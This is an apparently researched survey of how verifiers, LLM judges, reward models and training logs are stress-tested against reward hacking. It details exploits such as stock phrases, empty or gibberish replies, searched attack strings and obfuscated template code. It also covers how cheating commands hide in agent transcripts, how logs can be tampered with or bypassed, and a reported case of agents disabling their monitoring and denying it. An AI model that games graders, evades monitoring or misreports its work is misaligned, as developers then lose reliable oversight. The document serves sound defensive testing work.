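An ordinary accuracy test would have ranked Qwen2.5-72B among the best of these judges. Acceptance rates also varied widely between probes and between datasets, which the averages don't show. On competition maths problems, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the questions in one maths set and on none in a set of general questions. A tester who tried one probe on one dataset could easily have judged either model safe. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe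 current judges, but anyone can repeat the test on a new judge with very little compute.

Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the half-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest probes, but its agreement with humans was only 0.10. The acceptance rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues tentatively hypothesize that a large judge solves the question itself and then compares its solution with the reference. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, presents this hypothesis as the root cause, which goes beyond the evidence.

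Some results fit the hypothesis. A judge has nothing to solve if it isn't shown the question, and removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on the same arithmetic rose from 12.8% to 87.6% when it had to reason before its verdict and the majority of five attempts decided. On competition problems, which a model of that size could rarely solve, its rate rose only from 3.9% to 4.2%. But Llama-3-70B accepted 89% of the probes on the competition problems, most of which it can't have solved. Removing the question is also not a general fix. It only lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate on open-ended questions from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many answers to such questions make no sense to a grader who hasn't seen the question.

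### More accurate verifiers that fail in training

Qwen2.5-72B's high agreement with humans did not prevent the collapse. Huang and colleagues studied this gap between accuracy and usefulness by combining a rule-based maths checker with a small language model that rechecked every answer the rules rejected. When the second checker was an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters, the trained policy's best average on six maths benchmarks was 58.3, compared with 55.1 for the rules alone.

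They then fine-tuned that judge to make it more accurate. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. Training with the improved judge went well until about iteration 450, when the reward surged. GPT-4o re-graded answers to 1,000 sampled training problems at each saved checkpoint, and its scores did not rise with the reward. Benchmark accuracy fell and the run collapsed. The policy had learned to reply with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. GPT-4o can also wrongly accept stock phrases, as Zhao and colleagues' table shows, but its scores were accurate enough to reveal this hack.

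Huang and colleagues then attacked a range of verifiers with 13 patterns on about 471 problems. Four of the patterns show the main differences:

| Verifier | "I know the answer is correct" | Claim to have checked each step | Empty symbols | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf 1.5B judge | 21.7% | 25.5% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| The same judge, fine-tuned | 35.0% | 27.6% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| General-Verifier | 22.1% | 28.5% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
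| xVerify, 0.5B (discriminative) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| xVerify, 3B (discriminative) | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

These rates would not have predicted which judge was hacked in training. Fine-tuning halved the judge's weakness to gibberish, yet the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge hacked it with gibberish, while the policy trained with the original judge never hacked it. There was only one run with each judge, so the cause is unclear, and chance may explain why only one policy found the exploit.

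The discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, stand out for their robustness. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes a judge vulnerable because a confident claim in the answer can find its way into the judge's own argument. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues' yes-or-no judges didn't reason either, and one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, still accepted two thirds of the empty answers. Training for the task probably matters at least as much as skipping the reasoning. Both xVerify models had learned from about 190,000 labelled examples of answer checking, and Multi-sub RM, which also gives its verdict directly, had similar training and did nearly as well on the stock phrases. Gupta and Joshi report that in a later version of Huang and colleagues' study, a discriminative verifier also went through a training run without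 being hacked.

A robust and accurate verifier doesn't guarantee a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which xVerify, though far more accurate than the math-verify library, improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

### Searching for strings that a policy might write

A fixed list of probes covers only what its author thought of. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, automated the search for judges that answer "Yes" or "No" with their first token. Such a judge computes a score z for each possible next token, and its verdict depends on the difference

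$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}}$$

The answer is rejected if F is positive and accepted if F is negative. The search looks for short strings that make F negative when they replace the answer.

The attack gives the judge model a question and a cue to write a solution, then collects the most likely continuations: 300 of one token, 200 of two tokens, and so on down to five of seven tokens. It puts each string into the answer slot of the real judging prompt, keeps those that turn a rejection into an acceptance, and ranks them by how many questions they work on. Earlier attacks used gradients to build strings so improbable that a policy would practically never write them. Strings drawn from a language model's likely output are much closer to what a policy might produce, although the policy is usually a different model from the judge.

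The search found strings that together fooled the judge on over 90% of the questions for 22 of 24 pairs of judge and dataset. A question counts towards that figure if any of the hundreds of strings in the pool works on it. With Llama-3.3-70B on one maths set, the best single string worked on 32.7% of questions, the best 70 together on 71%, and all 936 on 99.85%. Li and colleagues also appended the strings to plausible wrong answers, which is closer to what happens in training. The success rate was then 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a maths judge built on Llama, 27.5% for a small Llama model, and at most 23% for judges from the Qwen and Gemma families.

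Some of these weaknesses are easy to filter out. Most of the strings that fooled Omni-Judge contained formatting markers or phrases copied from the judging template. In a test with strings found on other model families, removing all strings with these features cut the rate at which Omni-Judge was fooled from 30.4% to 1.4%. The same filter lowered Qwen3-30B's rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words were enough to fool it. The reply "Okay," alone worked on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset.

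Li and colleagues tested whether a policy would find such exploits by itself. They used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 maths problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, and gave the policy no attack strings. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge rewarded at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. Five of the ten runs, each with a different random seed, collapsed on this dataset, and three of ten collapsed on a second. Across both datasets, 88% of the false positives were empty replies, which were not in the pool of attack strings because every string there has at least one token.

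The static test was wrong about two other verifiers, overstating the weakness of Omni-Judge and understating that of General-Verifier. Strings from the pool fooled Omni-Judge on nearly every question in three of four datasets, but a policy trained against it did not collapse, because the policy never wrote those strings. The pool's success rate against General-Verifier stayed under 4%, yet all five runs with that verifier collapsed. When a reply broke off before giving an answer, General-Verifier made one up in its own reasoning and approved it. Its low score was already doubtful, because Li and colleagues also recorded almost no false positives when they tried Zhao and colleagues' ten probes on it, although Zhao and colleagues had measured rates as high as 87%.

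A stronger policy, with 7 billion parameters, relied less on such tricks. In three runs with the Qwen3-30B judge, it produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold for collapse.

### What retraining a judge achieves

One response is to train the judge on the attacks. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled them all as wrong. They added these to the 160,000 ordinary examples behind Multi-sub RM and trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on the combined set. The new judge accepted 0.1% of the stock phrases on average, and its agreement with humans stayed at 0.90. Multi-sub RM, trained on the ordinary examples alone, had accepted 1.1%. The untrained base model had accepted 12.6%, though with a different prompt, so the ordinary examples may account for most of the reduction. Zhao and colleagues did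 not report using the new judge to train a policy.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge, Qwen3-30B, on 10,000 examples, half of them right answers and half a mixture of attack strings and realistic wrong answers. They then repeated the ten training runs with the retrained judge. The mean number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and no run collapsed on either dataset. A few disastrous runs had inflated the original mean, but the median also fell, from 168 to 40. Across both datasets, the number of empty replies that earned a reward fell from 11,594 to 74. However, two of the ten runs with the retrained judge on the first dataset still degenerated into very short answers.

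Retraining did not remove every exploit. Li and colleagues ran the search again on two general-purpose models with a different random seed and kept the 3,954 strings that the earlier search had not found. Against four retrained judges, these strings worked on 8.75% to 31% of questions. Against the judge from the training runs, they worked on 10.25%. When the researchers instead searched the output of two retrained judges, none of the 50 candidates worked on one and none of the 807 worked on the other. A search that starts from the judge can therefore miss strings that another model, such as the policy in a reward loop, would write.

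The 10.25% includes every question on which any one of almost 4,000 strings works, so I would not use it to predict how often a policy will hack the judge. But it means that the judge's clean record against a half-billion-parameter policy is weak evidence of how it would fare against a policy that explores more widely.

Retraining can also make a judge easier to fool. Before retraining, strings from other model families fooled Omni-Judge on 30% of questions. Li and colleagues then retrained it on the ten strings that had fooled other models on the most questions in the original search, and the figure rose to 98%. Retraining on ten strings chosen to cover nine different types brought it down to 4%, but retraining on fifty strings raised it to nearly 100%, because 41 of the fifty came from two types. They trained only one judge per setting, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the practical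 advice to vary the kinds of attack rather than add more examples of one kind seems sound.

### Training an adversary against a reward model

A preference reward model poses a further problem for the tester because there is no reference answer to show that a high-scoring reply is a mistake. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use a second reward model instead. They count an output as a likely exploit if the target model scores it highly and the second model scores it very badly.

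They train a language model by reinforcement learning to produce such outputs. For a prompt x and reply y, with R₁ the target's score and R₂ the other model's, the adversary's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold T(x) is the average score that the target gives to an ordinary model's replies to the same prompt. The constant C keeps the reward low until the target's score passes this threshold, so the adversary first has to raise that score. After that, most of the reward comes from lowering the other model's score, because λ is about ten. Without that weight, the adversary would also collect replies that both models score well but one scores much higher. A final filter keeps only replies on which the two models disagree far more than normal.

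Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and had people compare each adversarial reply with an ordinary one. An attack counted as successful when the reward model scored the adversarial reply higher but the people preferred the ordinary one. The success rate was 100% against Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% against a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, and 79% against Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model. By comparison, training a policy for too long against the same models succeeded in 18% to 24% of cases. The Skywork model rewarded replies that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest gave high scores to text without punctuation.

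To repair the reward models, they worked with smaller ones of 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary reply marked as better and an adversarial one marked as worse, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional reward model.

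The gain was mostly in stability, as the best policy reached during training was only slightly better. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, probably because the adversary's outputs resemble one another. The procedure took three times as much computing time as ordinary training. The adversary's failure after two rounds shows only that this particular adversary could find no more attacks, as with the weak hacker that stopped on KernelBench.

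### Rewording the steps of a solution

Process reward models are meant to reward sound reasoning rather than a lucky final answer, but the policy writes every step they score. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), cited by Gupta and Joshi, tested whether the scores track logic or style. The researchers trained a policy with GRPO against a process reward model, then rephrased the policy's solutions and scored them again. Rephrasing should not change a score that tracks logic, but it removed 43% of the reward the policy had gained in training.

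This is a metamorphic test, like rewriting 1/2 as 0.5, and it needs no answer key. It is only a partial measure, because the 57% that remained after rewording isn't necessarily better reasoning. A policy can also learn to add safe, trivial steps that score well in any wording. One of the process reward models had resisted gradient-based attacks, but the policy still exploited it during training.

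In *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), a small policy's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 71% to 31% when a process reward model supplied the whole reward. Using that model only on problems where every rollout had failed avoided this reward hacking, because the policy could no longer get more reward for well-scored steps than for a right answer.

### Perturbing correct actions

Developers can limit what a judge decides. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents handle messages, calendars and shopping on a simulated smartphone. When an agent's action changes something, the verifier compares that action with a list of correct actions. Code checks exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model judges only free text, such as the wording of the reply.

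Froger and colleagues first test the verifier by mutation, altering the correct actions so that they either stay correct or become wrong. The test is quick enough to repeat after every code change, but they acknowledge that it catches only behaviour they anticipated and that real agents may never act like the altered examples.

They therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand. The verifier, which splits the work between code and a language-model judge, agreed with 98% of the labels, and 99% of the runs it accepted were right. A language model that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt agreed with only 72%, and barely half of the runs it accepted were right, so splitting the work appears to have improved accuracy.

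An agent in training had nonetheless beaten an early version of the judge. In search tasks, only the final message to the user counts, so the result depends almost entirely on the judge. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex template code, whose nested conditions appeared to compute the answer but never stated it. The code was too complex for the judge, which accepted it. Froger and colleagues added a general check on message style, and the hacking stopped in later runs. None of their altered actions would have suggested this attack, because nobody altering a correct message would think to replace it with a page of broken code.

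### Why a panel of judges helps less than expected

A panel of judges is harder to fool than a single judge only if the judges make different errors. Suppose nine judges each accept a wrong answer 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority would accept it only about 2% of the time. If they all made the same errors, the majority would accept it 20% of the time, just as a single judge would.

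Real panels are closer to the bad case than their size implies. Gupta and Joshi cite *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent judges. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If the errors of any two judges have correlation c, then n judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

independent ones. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.44 is enough to bring the number down to two. As c stays fixed and the panel grows, the number approaches 1/c, or about 2.3, so adding more judges of the same sort is nearly useless.

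More sophisticated ways of combining judges' votes have had mixed results. In Kohli's study, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that models the judges' shared biases. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralized two of the stock phrases. Neither study used its panel to train a policy.

Training could make the correlation worse, because it rewards the policy for finding wrong answers that most of the panel accepts. The size of this effect depends on whether exploits that work on one judge also work on others. The phrase "Thought process:" fooled Qwen2.5-72B and both Llama judges on almost 90% of the questions in one maths set. With the strings that Li and colleagues found on a small Llama model, the share of bad replies that a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored highly rose from 38% to 81%. Bukharin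 and colleagues found that their attacks on one Nvidia reward model did not work on the other. This is limited evidence that exploits don't carry over, because they had trained the attack on the larger model to produce replies that the smaller one scored badly. Their method also can't find replies that both models wrongly score highly, which are the ones that would get past a panel.

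## Testing the logs that are meant to show cheating

No set of attacks on a verifier finds every exploit, so developers also use records of the training run to detect when a policy starts to cheat. Training curves plot summary figures such as average reward against the training step. Rollout transcripts contain what the policy read, wrote and ran in each attempt. System records cover the software around the policy, including file accesses, network connections and the hash of the grading code (a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes).

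| Record | Who writes it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curve | The training software, from the verifier's scores | That something changed, and when | Whether the policy deserved its scores |
| Rollout transcript | The agent software, with much of the text coming from the policy | Which commands the agent issued and how it explained them | Events elsewhere on the machine, such as which files the grader read |
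| System record | The operating system or the evaluation host | Whether the agent opened a protected file or changed the grader | Whether a permitted action was an honest way to do the task |

### Curves that rise while the answers get worse

Some training methods use no answer key and instead reward each rollout whose answer matches the most common one in its group. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) used this majority vote to train a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on maths problems. At first the model did at least as well on three benchmarks as a copy trained with the correct answers. Then its benchmark accuracy fell while the training reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one majority-vote run from this work, reward accuracy (the share of rewards that an answer key would also have given) fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

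The average reward can rise while reward accuracy falls. Suppose the right answer is 12, two of eight rollouts answer 13, and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The most common answer is 13, so two rollouts wrongly get a reward of 1 and six rightly get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the reward accuracy is 75%. Training makes 13 more common. Once all eight rollouts answer 13, the average reward is 1 and the reward accuracy is zero.

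The update contains nothing to stop this. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy for that reward has a new probability p′ given by

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each training step moves the model only part of the way towards the majority answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Tuning the settings only delayed the collapse, and even the most stable configuration failed at around 1,000 steps.

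Other curves are of limited use. When the researchers rewarded the model for the probability it assigned to its own output, its answers became very short, which a plot of response length would show. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are, is harder to interpret. It fell during majority-vote training, even in the early phase when the model was improving, because a policy becomes more certain as it settles on an answer, right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi advise against using entropy as a sign that training is going well.

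Even a curve of true accuracy can fail to show that a model has lost the ability to solve some problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority-vote training in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. The models must have become more reliable on problems they could already solve some of the time.

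### A reference check that training never uses

The remedy is to plot a second score beside the training reward. At regular intervals, the developer scores a sample of rollouts with the reference check and compares those scores with the training reward. Huang and colleagues found their policy's gibberish answers this way, using GPT-4o as the reference.

The sample doesn't need to be large. If the developer re-checks 200 rewards, each from a different problem, and 80% are right, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 80% to 48%, but not a slow loss of two or three points.

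The reference score has to be excluded from the model's training updates. If it contributed to the reward, training would favour outputs that fool both checks, and agreement between the checks would no longer be independent evidence. Using the reference score to choose which version of the model to keep causes a milder form of the same problem, so the final evaluation needs a different check.

A separate reference can still be fooled. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained policies against judges that reasoned before giving a verdict. The resulting outputs achieved an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark and also fooled the stronger judge that served as the reference, so the score curves from both judges would have looked healthy.

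### Planting a bias and searching the logs for it

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when cheating began or, therefore, whether a person or model reading the logs found it in time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* solves this with a test environment called CHERRL. One judge scores each answer against a rubric. A second judge looks for a planted feature, such as self-praise, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds it. The researchers train the policy on the total but record the two parts separately.

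They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, planting one of four biases in each run. They marked the start of hacking as the first step where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature had both passed a threshold. Because the choice of thresholds is arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most common result.

| Planted bias | Start of hacking, instruction-following tasks | Start of hacking, medical questions |
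|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Polite closing phrases | Never | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A fixed layout | Step 301 | Never |

A developer who read the logs up to step 400 and found nothing could not have ruled out self-praise. How long a feature took to spread was related to how often it accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. Self-praise was more common in poor answers and took longest to spread, while the features that spread within 116 steps were about equally common in good and poor answers. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that a trigger's association with correct answers affects what the policy learns. The researchers suspect that the two biases the policy never exploited were too rare in its answers, and that longer training might have changed the result.

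They then built an agent to work out from the logs when hacking began. It could see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, measured how common that feature was at different steps, and narrowed down when hacking started. They compared the agent with alternatives including Claude Code (Anthropic's general coding agent) and a simple monitor that judged three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

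| Log reader | Hacked runs detected | Total dating error | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 steps | $0.05 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 steps | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 steps | $1.56 |
| Fixed monitor, Qwen3.5-plus | 3 of 6 | 217 steps, on the three detected | $0.003 |

The fixed monitor is weak because an answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless by itself and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer ends that way. Showing the monitor the scores as well didn't help. Comparing only the first and last steps is not enough either. In a development run, an agent that did this dated the hacking to step 631, although the planted word had begun to spread at around step 116.

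A second version of the specialized agent, which ran on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, dated the self-praise on medical questions to within one step but wrongly attributed it to a formatting template. A developer who relied on that explanation would have repaired the wrong part of the judge. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison does not measure how often these readers would raise a false alarm.

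### Finding one command among hundreds

An agent's cheating may consist of a single command in a very long transcript. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, introduces HackBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models can find such cheating. It contains 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, such as training a model to be as accurate as possible. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack.

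Only 41 of the transcripts contain natural hacks, because agents seldom cheated when their instructions forbade it, and those that did used few methods. The researchers made the other 128 by planting hacks in real transcripts. A language model inserted commands that, for example, added the test data to the training data. It then edited the later terminal output to match the commands' effects. Two other models checked each result, and people decided the cases where those two disagreed.

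The log reader has to return the numbers of the guilty commands. Precision P is the share of the commands it flags that are guilty, and recall R is the share of guilty commands that it flags. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If only one command in a log shows cheating and a reader flags it along with three others, the reader's precision is 25%, recall is 100% and F1 score is 40%. The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low, so a reader can't get a high score just by flagging everything.

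| Log reader | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.88 | 69.68 | 72.64 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 61.47 | 67.87 | 64.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.99 | 54.84 | 68.55 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.33 | 37.40 | 32.96 |

The researchers calculated F1 for each transcript and then averaged the scores, so the F1 scores in the table are lower than F1 calculated from the average precision and recall beside them.

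The best score, 64.88 by Claude Opus 5, may understate how much of the cheating it noticed. A reader that notices a hack but flags the command next to it scores zero, although a developer who looked at that part of the transcript would probably find the hack. However, the test may be too easy because GPT-5.6 Sol screened the transcripts for candidate natural hacks, and any it missed never entered the benchmark.

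The most important omission is honest transcripts, since all 169 contain a hack. Suppose 1% of runs contain cheating, and a reader detects 90% of those but flags 5% of honest runs. Only about 15% of the flagged runs would then contain cheating. A developer needs to know the false-alarm rate before acting on the flags, and measuring it requires transcripts that people have checked and found honest.

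Log readers do better on simpler cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a language-model judge with human review on programming problems where agents could hardcode the test answers or edit the test files. The judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Research transcripts are longer, and recognising a hack in them may require knowing, for example, that a smaller evaluation model isn't an acceptable substitute for the required one.

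Comparing runs can help here too. In a study of coding agents that Gupta and Joshi cite, showing a detector ten transcripts together raised its average F1 from 0.45 to 0.63, but its scores on hacks that depended on the meaning of the task stayed between 0 and 0.4.

### Events that a transcript leaves out

A transcript may lack the fact that would reveal cheating, however carefully someone reads it. *BenchShield* describes a task in which agents had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. One agent wrote a program that compared the records. Another found the hidden answers online and converted them to the required format. Both got full marks, and nothing in the second agent's submission showed where the answers had come from.

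BenchShield adds probes to the evaluation software to collect system records, such as network activity, the files that reach the grader and the origin of the reward. With this evidence, it was 96% accurate in telling whether an agent had used an opportunity to cheat or merely had one available, compared with 36% for a detector given only the transcript. If evidence is missing or contradictory, the verdict is "Inconclusive", so missing records are not treated as a sign that the agent was honest.

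System records can also be incomplete. BenchShield's recorder runs outside the agent's container, so it cannot directly record the commands and file edits inside. It reconstructs them from the agent software's own list of tool calls, and it does not cover programs that open raw network connections. Even a complete record of a download needs interpretation, because the same web page can be legitimate evidence in one task and a leaked answer key in another.

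### Attacking the records

A tester can attack the records as directly as the verifier. The simplest test is to run the recorded version of the verifier on saved outputs and compare the scores with the log. If the log has a 1 for `second_largest` and the rerun gives a 0, someone may have changed the verifier or the log, or the tests may give different results from run to run. Recomputing the average reward from the individual scores can also reveal that the plotting code silently drops rollouts that crash. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the verifier, so scores that match can still be wrong.

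The rerun requires the full output, the extracted answer, the judge's reply and the verifier's version and settings, not just the final scores. BenchShield seals the evidence from each run in a bundle and bases its verdict only on that bundle, so a developer can improve the checker and apply it to old runs without running the agents again.

The next test is to tamper with the log and see whether an alarm sounds. Many systems protect their logs with a hash chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, each entry stores a hash computed from its own content x, its sequence number n and the previous entry's hash:

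$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\, n,\, x_n)$$

Changing an entry changes its hash, so it no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. A checker recomputes the hashes from the beginning of the log and reports the first mismatch.

A hash chain does not detect every kind of tampering. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-designed genomes, points out that the chain is still valid if someone cuts off the end. Someone who controls the log can also rewrite it and compute new hashes. Detecting either requires a copy of the entry count and the latest hash, kept where that person cannot change it.

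| Tampering | Hash chain alone | Chain with count and latest hash stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete an entry in the middle | Alarm | Alarm |
| Cut off the last entries | No alarm | Alarm |
| Rewrite entries and recompute the hashes | No alarm | Alarm |
| Never record the event | No alarm | No alarm |

The outside copy protects only the entries written before the developer last updated it. Cheating is most likely to escape detection through the last row. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident log for agents that protects the events that reach the recorder, but it explicitly does not aim to guarantee that all events reach it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which the software running an agent kept its own hash-chained log. That log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged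 all 28.

One authenticated log entry, together with a full list of what the agent was allowed to do, can prove that the agent broke a rule, but a log can show that it never broke one only if no action could have bypassed the recorder. A tester can check for ways to bypass the recorder by running a script that reads a protected file in several ways, such as directly, through a copied link and through a second program that the script starts. Each read should produce an entry. Atinafu and Cohen's file log could miss the read made by the second program.

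The last comparison is between the agent's account of its work and the system records. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Planted files like those in Roth and colleagues' experiment make the comparison easy, because the access record shows whether the agent opened them, and testers can then check whether it disclosed this in its final report.

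### What a training report should include

Outside researchers can't use records kept inside a company to check whether a published result is sound. Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their verifiers well enough for anyone to reproduce the errors, and they propose a list of items to report, most of which would expose a particular fault.

| Item to report | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|
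| Verifier version, answer-extraction settings and coverage | Right answers rejected for their layout, or replies that the verifier cannot parse |
| The unit that a judge scores, and the limit on its output | Errors averaged away in an overall score, or verdicts cut off before the end |
| The grader for the final evaluation, named separately | An apparent gain that comes from a change of grader |
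| False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training | An exploit that the policy learned during the run |
| Adversarial probes of model verifiers, and the rate of invalid responses | Rewards for empty answers, or a judge that often gives no usable verdict |
| A reference score beside the training reward | Reward that rises without better answers |
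| The final version of the model as well as the best one | A collapse late in training |
| Success within several attempts as well as on one | A policy that has lost solutions it used to find occasionally |
| Results from several random seeds | A lucky run |
| More than one model family, with random rewards and format-only rewards for comparison | Gains that don't depend on correct rewards |
| Benchmarks newer than the model, and a test for memorized questions | Answers recalled from earlier training |
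| Results by problem and category | Losses hidden by an average |
| Reward accuracy, when there is no answer key | Agreement on wrong answers |
| Audited reference answers, and example solutions filtered by true success | A faulty answer key, or cheating learned from examples |
| Published verdicts and code | Scores that nobody else can reproduce |

Measuring the verifier at the start and end of training matters because its error rates can change greatly with the outputs it grades. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. This result compares different models rather than following one through training, so it shows that a large change is possible but not how often it happens.

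The comparison with random rewards has more direct support. In one study they cite, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Reporting only the second figure would have made the verifier seem responsible for the whole gain, most of which also occurred with random rewards. The gains largely disappeared on a newer benchmark and in other model families, which is why the list includes those as well.

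The list is less complete for agents because it omits file-access records, evidence that the grader stayed unchanged, and the results of tampering with the log. Gupta and Joshi built it mainly from studies of maths and short programs, where the policy usually has no access to the machine that scores it. A developer training agents would need to add these items, since an agent that can alter the grader or its logs can also falsify many of the figures in the table.

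## Testing the formula that turns scores into a training signal

Even if the verifier is right about every rollout and the log is complete, training can still go wrong, because the update uses advantages instead of raw scores. A rollout's advantage depends on the rest of its group. When k of K rollouts pass, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, give the advantage of each pass as

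$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

For a group of eight, this gives:

| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

A false positive that is the only pass in its group therefore gets seven times the advantage it would get alongside six correct answers. Lone passes mostly occur on tasks the policy can rarely solve, so false positives are reinforced most strongly where right answers are scarce. Li and colleagues use this to choose which rollouts to check. By the same arithmetic, false negatives are penalized most on easy tasks. If the verifier wrongly rejects a right answer while the other seven pass, the rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.47.

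### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Like Lambert, Verma warns that the division favours very easy and very hard tasks, but only a rollout whose result differs from all the others in its group gets a larger advantage. With the division, the squared advantages add up to seven in any group with both passes and failures, so by this measure every mixed group has the same weight. Without it, they add up to 0.875 in a group with one pass and 2 in a group with four, so the lopsided group has less than half the weight of the even one.

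The division also changes what training maximizes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that, with large groups, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of the pass rate p. Raising one task's pass rate from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising another task's from 50% to 51%.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls it a difficulty bias and removes the division. Lambert objects that a rare success on a hard task may be a valuable training signal. The objection is sound if the success is real. But if a policy solves a task 1% of the time and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half of the passes on that task are false.

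I think the most relevant evidence is from Li and colleagues' runs in Countdown-Code, an environment where the policy solves arithmetic puzzles and can cheat the test. Dropping the division while keeping the same scheme for catching hacks raised the share of correct rollouts late in training by 4 to 11 points across three seeds, though answers also became longer.

Comparisons like this also change the size of the update. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when only one response in a group passes, dropping the division by the standard deviation shrinks that response's advantage nearly threefold in a group of eight, and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. The standard deviation of scores of 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, so removing the division can't scale their advantages up, although Lambert says that it does. A developer who switches formulas without retuning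 the learning rate is therefore testing the new formula and a different update size together.

### Tests with known answers

The advantage code is easy to test because the right output is known for any set of invented scores. These tests assume groups of eight scores and the unbiased standard deviation.

| Input | Expected result | Fault that another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Eight equal scores | Every advantage is 0 | Division by zero, or amplified rounding errors |
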